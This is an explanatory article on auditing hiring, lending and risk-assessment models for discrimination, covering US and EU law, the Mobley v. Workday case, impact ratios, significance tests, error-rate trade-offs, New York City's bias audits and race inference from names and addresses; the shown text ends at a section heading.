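# Measuring algorithmic discrimination: interpretable models, causal methods and explanation methods compared

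## What does it mean for a model to discriminate?

Algorithmic discrimination is unequal treatment of people by a computer model, or unequal results from its use, along lines such as race, sex, age or disability. It can arise, for example, when banks use models to decide who gets credit, employers use them to screen applications, or courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An auditor is anyone who checks such a model for discrimination, whether a regulator, a journalist, a plaintiff's expert or the company's own staff. Auditors who agree on all the data can still disagree about whether a model discriminates, because they define discrimination differently.

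### From inputs to a decision

A model of this kind is a formula or program that takes facts about a person and returns a number, the score. For a loan applicant, the inputs might be income, existing debt, years in their current job and postcode, and the score might be the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. Developers usually create the formula by training. They collect past cases with known results, say ten thousand old loans, and have a program adjust the weight on each input until the scores match those results as closely as possible. If prejudice influenced those cases, the fitted weights can reproduce it.

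The lender then picks a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, an applicant who scores 0.83 gets the loan and an applicant who scores 0.78 does not. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.85, neither applicant gets the loan, even though the model has not changed.

Sometimes a model produces a score and a person then makes the decision. Workday, a US company, sells recruiting software that includes Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting, and Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening. In court filings covered in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday maintains that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. An auditor of such a system has to say whether the audit tests the score or what people did after seeing it.

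The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected attributes, such as race, sex and age. The obvious precaution is to leave these attributes out of the inputs, which gives a blind model. Workday has publicly defended its technology this way. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes the company as saying that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits".

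Withholding a protected attribute from a model does less than it seems to, because other inputs can be proxies, meaning that they carry information about that attribute. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode is a proxy for race. One of the people suing Workday alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness from an application, such as medical leave or, in Sellers' account, gaps in employment history. A model can learn to penalise such gaps even if no one has entered a disability in the training data. But many useful inputs, including income, are proxies to some degree, so finding one does little to show whether a model discriminates.

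### Two legal categories

In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. A lender does this if it deducts points from every woman's score or sets a higher threshold for women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. The law firm Parsons Behle gives the example of a job requirement to lift 100 pounds. The requirement applies to both sexes but excludes more women than men, and it is unlawful unless the employer can show business necessity, roughly that the job requires such lifting.

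The concept of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

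Title VII sets out three steps for a disparate-impact case, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) explains. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Each step requires a different kind of evidence from an auditor, and a difference between two groups' success rates is not enough on its own to complete the first step.

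European law has the close counterparts of direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on the ground of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The match is imperfect. US disparate treatment turns on motive, while a European claimant need not prove one. And in the *Dekker* case of 1990 the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, so a sufficiently tight proxy can count as the attribute itself. (Statisticians also speak of direct and indirect effects. Those are quantities, and a large one is not yet a legal finding of anything.)

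Using a model that does not take a protected trait as an input does not easily count as disparate treatment, unless someone deliberately chose proxies for that trait. Most complaints about models in the United States are therefore about disparate impact, a category the federal government is now trying to narrow.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, sent an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional.

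The office reasons that nearly every job requirement screens out more of one group than of another. An employer who can lose a lawsuit over the gap alone therefore has a motive to monitor the racial make-up of its results and correct them, and correcting results by race is itself racial discrimination. The office's example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city for doing so. A developer who retrains a hiring model to narrow a racial gap is arguably in the same position as New Haven.

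The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. This is in tension with *Griggs*, where the trial court had found no such intent. The office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination was still serious, because Duke Power's jobs were rigidly segregated and the company introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect.

The opinion would change the three-step test most at business necessity. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and scores on the SAT, the US college entrance exam, qualify. The office also insists that plaintiffs prove the specific practice caused the gap and produce an alternative that works equally well. These demands are less new. The Supreme Court required plaintiffs to isolate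 the responsible practice in *Wards Cove* in 1989, and Congress kept that requirement when it overrode another part of the decision. So plaintiffs need causal evidence, not just a raw gap, whether or not the office's reading prevails.

The opinion is advice within the executive branch. It does not amend Title VII or remove private or state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. But a 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate-impact theory in federal enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule for comparing groups' selection rates, were still in force when the office wrote the opinion. Law360's *EEOC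 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

California is moving in the opposite direction. Its Fair Employment and Housing Act makes a company that screens applicants for an employer directly liable for its own part in the screening. In June 2026, a federal judge let claims under the act proceed against Workday, even for applicants who live and seek work in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that the company designs and runs its tools from California.

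The European Union's AI Act classifies AI used in hiring and credit assessment as high-risk and requires its providers to take steps to detect and correct bias. These obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. National Law Review lists both employment and credit systems in this group. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight bodies. Europe's bans on direct and indirect discrimination apply regardless of these dates.

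The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes some audits easier. Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

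### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case has gone far without anyone measuring whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes of his applying. He claims disparate impact by race, age and disability. The EEOC supported him earlier in the case.

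In May 2025 the court in San Francisco allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard at that stage a "low bar". In early 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age-discrimination statute protects job applicants, as HR Dive reported, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the point. Her June order let the California claims and the disability-proxy claim continue, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's summary for the law firm Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked for permission to add it.

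More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to reject the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

The evidence so far is thin, partly because the plaintiffs have struggled to get it. Workday has tested its products for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data because the company's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the company has no legal right to demand them from the customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, add that some of those customers had told the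 plaintiffs to get the records from Workday.

Bot Mutiny reports that Workday now argues the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, which was missing from the data obtained in the case. Workday also compares the outcomes in applicants' declarations, which describe rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a weak causal test because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, the declarations come from people who joined a lawsuit, and employers that switch the features on may differ from those that leave them off. A better test would send comparable applications through the same opening with the feature on and then off.

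### What an auditor can get at

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on access. Records of decisions, which Mobley's lawyers have been requesting, list who applied, what was known about them and what happened. They cover real applicants and include what human recruiters did with the scores. An auditor who can query the model can submit invented applicants and change one entry at a time to see how the score changes, but can't learn from this who really applies. Access to the model itself means having its rules or weights, which may be all an auditor needs if the model is a short list of rules, but may be of little help without further tools if it has millions of weights.

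The methods use this access in different ways. The simplest compares outcomes between groups and needs only records that include each person's group. If the model is interpretable, meaning that a person can read its full calculation, the auditor can look up how it treats each input. Causal methods estimate how much of a gap the protected attribute produces and by what route, usually from records and assumptions about which variables affect which others. Explanation methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, describe which inputs drove a given prediction. An auditor applies them to a finished model, commonly by querying it many times.

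### An invented lender

A made-up example lets us compare these methods on the same numbers. A lender receives 2,000 loan applications, 1,000 each from groups A and B. For each applicant, it records the group, whether the applicant has a steady job record, and the decision.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a steady job record | 700 | 400 |
| Approved, with a steady record | 630 (90%) | 320 (80%) |
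| Without a steady job record | 300 | 600 |
| Approved, without a steady record | 60 (20%) | 60 (10%) |
| All approved | 690 (69%) | 380 (38%) |

The lender approves 69% of group A and 38% of group B, a gap of 31 percentage points. How much of that is discrimination?

Someone looking for disparate treatment would probably start by comparing applicants with the same job record. Among them, B's approval rate is 10 points lower, whether or not that record is steady. The records are consistent with several explanations for this gap. The lender refuses some applicants with steady records and approves some without, so it must also be weighing something the table does not include. If that is existing debt, and B's applicants have more of it, the gap might have nothing to do with group membership as such. If it is the postcode, the gap might have a lot to do with group membership. The lender could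 also be using the group itself.

Someone looking for disparate impact would start from the full 31-point gap and examine the job record. The record is a proxy for group membership, because 64% of the applicants who have a steady record belong to A and 67% of those who lack one belong to B. A lender could still defend using it if people with steady jobs repay more often. The lender would have to check its old loans to find out whether they do, and whether another input would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap.

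Only 40% of B have a steady job record, and this may be because local employers have been turning B's members away. If so, the lender is passing on a wrong that other people did, and we can't decide by arithmetic whether to count that against the lender. The 31-point gap could also understate the harm. If B's applicants were better risks than A's on everything missing from the table, a fair lender would have approved more of B than of A.

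## How do auditors measure gaps between groups?

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision. The lender's selection rates are its approval rates, 69% for group A and 38% for group B. The group gap is the difference between them, 31 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For B it is 0.38 / 0.69, or 0.55, so B's applicants get loans a little more than half as often as A's.

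### Ratios and significance tests

Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparity large enough to call for a justification. The agencies wrote the rule for hiring, but the same calculation works for any yes-or-no decision, and the lender's ratio is far below 0.8. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

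The same 10-point gap in approval rates can produce very different ratios. Among applicants with a steady job record, the lender approves 90% of A and 80% of B, a ratio of 0.89, which passes. Among those without one, it approves 20% of A and 10% of B, a ratio of 0.50, which fails. If an auditor counts refusals instead of approvals, the disparity is larger among applicants with a steady record. B's applicants are twice as likely as A's to be refused in that group, but only an eighth more likely among applicants without a steady record. An auditor should probably report the rates themselves along with any ratio.

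A low ratio can also be luck, especially when there are few applicants. Auditors check for this with a two-sample z-test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p̂ × (1 − p̂) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together. The lender approves 1,070 of its 2,000 applicants, so p̂ is 0.535 and the denominator is 0.0223, meaning that chance would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points. The actual gap of 31 points is 13.9 times the typical one, so z is 13.9. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance produces a gap at least that large only 5% of the time when the underlying rates are equal.

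An audit needs both the impact ratio and the z-score. If a company with 100,000 applicants in each group selects 50% of one and 49% of the other, z is about 4.5, but the impact ratio is 0.98, and few people would call that a serious disparity. If a shop hires six of ten men and three of ten women, the impact ratio is 0.50, but z is only 1.35, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Auditors therefore often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z before they report adverse impact.

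The four-fifths rule may soon lose much of its official standing. The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of its hiring guidelines, the Uniform Guidelines. According to National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines, although OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to them from its regulations. Plaintiffs under Title VII will still have to prove a disparity, and they will presumably keep using selection rates and significance tests to do so.

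### Counting mistakes instead of approvals

Selection rates don't measure whether decisions were right. An auditor who knows each person's outcome can compare the groups' error rates instead. The lender's records don't allow this, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In another invented example, a court tests a tool that flags defendants as likely to be rearrested. It runs the tool on 1,000 defendants from group C and 1,000 from group D, releases all of them, and records who is rearrested.

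| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 400 |
| Rearrested, flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 300 | 440 |

The base rate is the share of a group who are rearrested, which is 50% in C and 40% in D. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of rearrested people whom the tool did not flag, which is 40% in both groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. It is 60% in both groups, so a judge can read a flag the same way for defendants from either group.

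The tool's false positive rate (FPR) differs between the groups, although the tool looks even-handed so far. The FPR is the share of people who are not rearrested but whom the tool flagged. It is 200 out of 500 (40%) in C and 160 out of 600 (27%) in D. Among people who are not rearrested, those from C are therefore 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as those from D.

No one needs to have built prejudice into the tool for this to happen. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the four quantities are tied together by an identity, where p is the base rate:

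FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting the people in a group of N. Of these, pN are rearrested, and the tool correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one, so the product of these two quantities is the number of false positives. Dividing it by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives the FPR. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the factor p/(1 − p) differs, so their false positive rates must differ too, except in trivial cases such as a tool that never raises a false flag. That factor is 1 in C and two thirds in D, so the false positive rate is 40% in C and two thirds of that, about 27%, in D.

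A developer could equalize the false positive rates, but only by giving up equal PPVs or equal FNRs. Suppose the tool flags 240 of D's 600 defendants who are not rearrested, instead of 160, and still flags 240 of the 400 who are. Both groups now have an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 40%. But only 50% of the flagged defendants from D are rearrested, against 60% from C, so a flag no longer indicates the same chance of rearrest in both groups. To keep D's PPV at 60% as well, the tool would have to flag 360 of the 400 defendants from D who are rearrested, but only 300 of the 500 from C.

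Many tools give a probability instead of a flag, and for these tools calibration corresponds to equal PPV. A tool is calibrated within a group if 70% of the members it scores at 0.7 are rearrested, and likewise for every other score. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a tool can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The conditions are that the tool is calibrated within both groups, that rearrested members have the same average score in both groups, and that members who are not rearrested also have the same average score in both groups.

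The proof uses calibration, which makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. If y is the average score of the people who are rearrested and x is the average score of the people who are not, then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). For C this means x = 1 − y, and for D it means x = ⅔(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, so the tool must give a 1 to everyone who will be rearrested and a 0 to everyone else.

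Even a tool that made no mistakes would have different selection rates for the two groups, because it would flag 50% of C and 40% of D. An auditor therefore has to decide which measure matters for the decision at hand, and two competent auditors can decide differently. Much of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, was about which measure to use.

Gaps in error rates are not always innocent. An auditor can use the identity to calculate how large a gap in false positive rates the base rates alone would produce. If the real gap is larger, the PPV or the FNR must also differ between the groups. The base rates are also measurements. If the police arrest members of C more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 50% and 40% reflects policing, and a tool calibrated to arrests will reproduce it.

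### Four million job applications

All of these measures also depend on which decisions the auditor counts together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much this matters. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics did not let the company veto the findings.

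Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game-play of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and those who score above 0.5 are "recommended". About 42% of applications are not recommended. Because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants who are not recommended as rejected, though they did not observe the employers' final decisions.

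Across all applications pooled together, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. This gives an impact ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues also report an average across positions, which is lower, at 0.84, but still passes. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a reassuring pooled analysis. But the federal guidelines apply the test job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated it for each position. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant.

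| Applicants | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The figures in the last column are corrected for multiple testing. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on 772 positions, could flag dozens of them even if every model treated the groups alike. The Benjamini–Hochberg method requires stronger evidence from each position, so that on average no more than about 5% of the positions it flags are false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures as their main result, but add that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much in practice, since a regulator can investigate a single employer without testing the others.

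The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. For Asian applicants, who were more numerous in the data, the figure is 29,320. Differences by sex alone were small, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men. When the data are split by both race and sex, however, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

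#### How pooling hides a gap

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor whose models recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The vendor's overall selection rates for men and women could still be identical.

Pooling can also mislead when every gap runs in the same direction, if the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a vendor screens for a warehouse job that takes most applicants and an analyst job that takes few:

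| | White applicants | Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 400 of 500 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst job | 100 of 500 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | above 1 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, yet Black applicants do slightly better than White applicants in the pooled figures. This is because Black applicants mostly applied for the job that is easier to get, which outweighs their lower chance of getting each job. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

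Pooling results even across similar jobs can hide adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by type of occupation, the impact ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. Yet 15 of the 48 positions tested in that group showed adverse impact before correction, and about one in six did after it. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which the combined ratio fell below 0.8 for any of the four racial groups.

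#### Small positions

Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each test. Following EEOC guidance, the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Most applicants had not reported it, and the researchers could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants.

With only 30 applicants in each group, a gap has to reach about 25 percentage points before it is statistically significant. If a model recommends 18 of 30 White applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.67, well under the threshold, but z is only 1.55, so the position is not flagged. A position with few applicants may therefore pass even though its model may well be as skewed as one that fails elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low for two other reasons. They leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their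 race, and they don't count affected applicants who did not report it.

A regulator judging one small employer can't do much about this except wait for more applicants. A vendor has records for many positions, so it could test each position and then combine the gaps found within them. This avoids the distortion in the pooled table above and still uses all the data. However, it would not show which positions had the gaps, and gaps in opposite directions could still cancel out.

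#### Gaps without demographic data

Unlike a résumé, which can reveal race through a name or an address, the pymetrics games contain no overt demographic information. The company also says it tries to remove bias from each model before use. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. I think the presence of gaps despite these precautions is at least as informative as their size.

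The gaps have two plausible explanations. The models score applicants by how closely their play resembles that of current staff, so if most of the staff come from one group, and groups differ on average in how they play, the scores will differ too. A model can also satisfy a constraint on the vendor's training data but violate it on actual applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not trace the gaps to particular games, so neither explanation is established.

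#### Repeated rejection

Because so many employers used the same vendor, Bommasani and colleagues could also follow individuals from one application to the next. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were. Both figures are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and the rate of total rejection was about what would be expected from independent decisions.

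The researchers then had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the simulation limited people to positions linked to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Comparing selection rates can't detect repeated rejection of the same people, because the same number of rejections can be spread across many people or concentrated on a few.

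### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* made calculating the impact ratio a legal requirement. Since July 2023, employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit has to give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. There is no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

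The median is a questionable cutoff because two groups can be equally likely to score above it and still have very different chances of an interview if the employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers. The law also allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge positions and employers. An audit that merged them would have missed the adverse impact they found at pymetrics.

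Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The rest may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

Just over half of the audits, 53%, included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. This figure is hard to interpret because the audits were so uneven. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. In 62%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was used for. Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law permits when real data are too scarce, but one of them had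 generated the scores with a random number function, so the audit measured nothing about the tool.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington also posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to report the same results from a shared analysis. The audits may have pooled data from several employers, which would be lawful, but a candidate who reads JetBlue's audit would then learn little about JetBlue specifically.

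In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. The comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published audits, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

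Those 17 concern matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and where the results were posted, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. They are not findings of discrimination. The 32 companies were also ones already known to have published an audit, so the comparison reveals nothing about employers that published none. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits itself, including the ones with duplicated results.)

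The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. This seems the most important gap, because rejected candidates have little way of knowing that an audit is missing or badly done.

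Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, though it covers the department's work in general. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Cause and justification

The lender's 31-point gap has a z of 13.9, which is too large to attribute to chance. The test can't separate the other possible explanations, such as existing debt or use of group membership itself, and collecting more applications would raise z without changing that.

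A passing ratio doesn't rule out discrimination by the lender either. B's ratio of 0.89 among applicants with a steady job record could still be the result of disparate treatment, which the four-fifths rule doesn't test for.

Selection rates alone cannot show whether a gap is justified. Bommasani and colleagues had data on 4.2 million applications, but no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance. They therefore could not determine whether any of the 82 positions had a defensible reason for its gap, or whether another model would have served the employer as well with a smaller gap.

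## What if race, sex or the true outcome is not recorded?

To calculate a group gap, an auditor has to know each applicant's group, but many data sets lack this information. About 60% of pymetrics' applicants had not given their race. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, bars lenders from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex when someone applies for a credit card or a car loan. Mortgages are the main exception, because a 1975 law requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race and sex.

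Lenders may also collect the data to test themselves, as long as they tell applicants that answering is voluntary. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, note that very few do, perhaps because the data could help someone sue them.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

US auditors usually get around this with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census tables to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It starts with the group's share among people with the same surname and updates it using the person's neighbourhood:

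P(group | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(neighbourhood | group)

Suppose the invented lender has not recorded its applicants' groups. One applicant is called Marlow and lives in Eastfield. In the census, 60% of Marlows belong to group A and 40% to group B. Eastfield is home to 1% of group A and 3% of group B. Multiplying the surname and address percentages for each group gives 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 for A and 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.018, gives a 67% chance that the applicant belongs to B and a 33% chance of A, down from 60% based on the surname alone.

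The multiplication is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. If most of B's Marlows came from one village and settled together in Eastfield, 67% would be too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. Tests on mortgage data, which include applicants' actual race, suggested that the critics were at least partly right.

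### Why the estimated gap can be too large or too small

BISG produces probabilities, which an auditor must then use to estimate the gap between groups. One method, thresholding, assigns each applicant to a group if the probability is above a cutoff, such as 50% or 80%, and drops anyone who doesn't reach it for any group. Another, weighting, counts the applicant from Eastfield as two thirds of a person in B and one third of a person in A. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out when each method gives a wrong estimate of the gap.

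To illustrate both errors, suppose the lender's applicants come from two neighbourhoods and the auditor infers each applicant's group from neighbourhood alone.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 600 of 800 (75%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Group B, approved | 140 of 200 (70%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Everyone, approved | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

The true gap is still 31 points, but the auditor sees only the bottom row and knows from the census that North is 80% A and South is 80% B. Thresholding at 50% labels everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B, so the estimated gap is 74 − 33 = 41 points. This is too large because the rule counts the successful B applicants in North as A and the less successful A applicants in South as B.

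Weighting gives A an approval rate of 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 33% = 65.8%, and B a rate of 0.2 × 74% + 0.8 × 33% = 41.2%. The estimated gap of 24.6 points is too small because weighting applies each neighbourhood's overall approval rate to both groups, and so misses the gap between A and B within each neighbourhood.

Thresholding can also understate the gap. If the lender approved 69% of A and 38% of B in both neighbourhoods, the overall approval rates would be 62.8% in North and 44.2% in South. The thresholded gap would then be 18.6 points instead of the true 31, because the mislabelled applicants would make the two groups' approval rates look more alike.

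Chen and colleagues compared estimated gaps with the true gaps on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, more so at higher cutoffs, and weighting understated them. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could overstate or understate the gap. At a cutoff of 90%, 63% of applicants fell into no group and dropped out of the analysis. The public data contain no surnames, so the study tested only neighbourhood as a proxy. Full BISG, which combines neighbourhood with surname, probably shares much of the error.

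Weighting seems the better choice, mainly because its error is easier to reason about. It underestimates the gap if A's applicants do better than B's with the same surname and neighbourhood, and overestimates it if they do worse. An auditor who is confident that the lender doesn't favour B among applicants who match on both can therefore report the weighted gap as a minimum.

A blind model gives the same decision to any two people with the same inputs, whatever their group. In principle, the weighted gap is therefore exactly correct if the auditor infers group from all of those inputs. But no census table gives the racial make-up of people with a particular income, debt and job history.

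### Reporting a range

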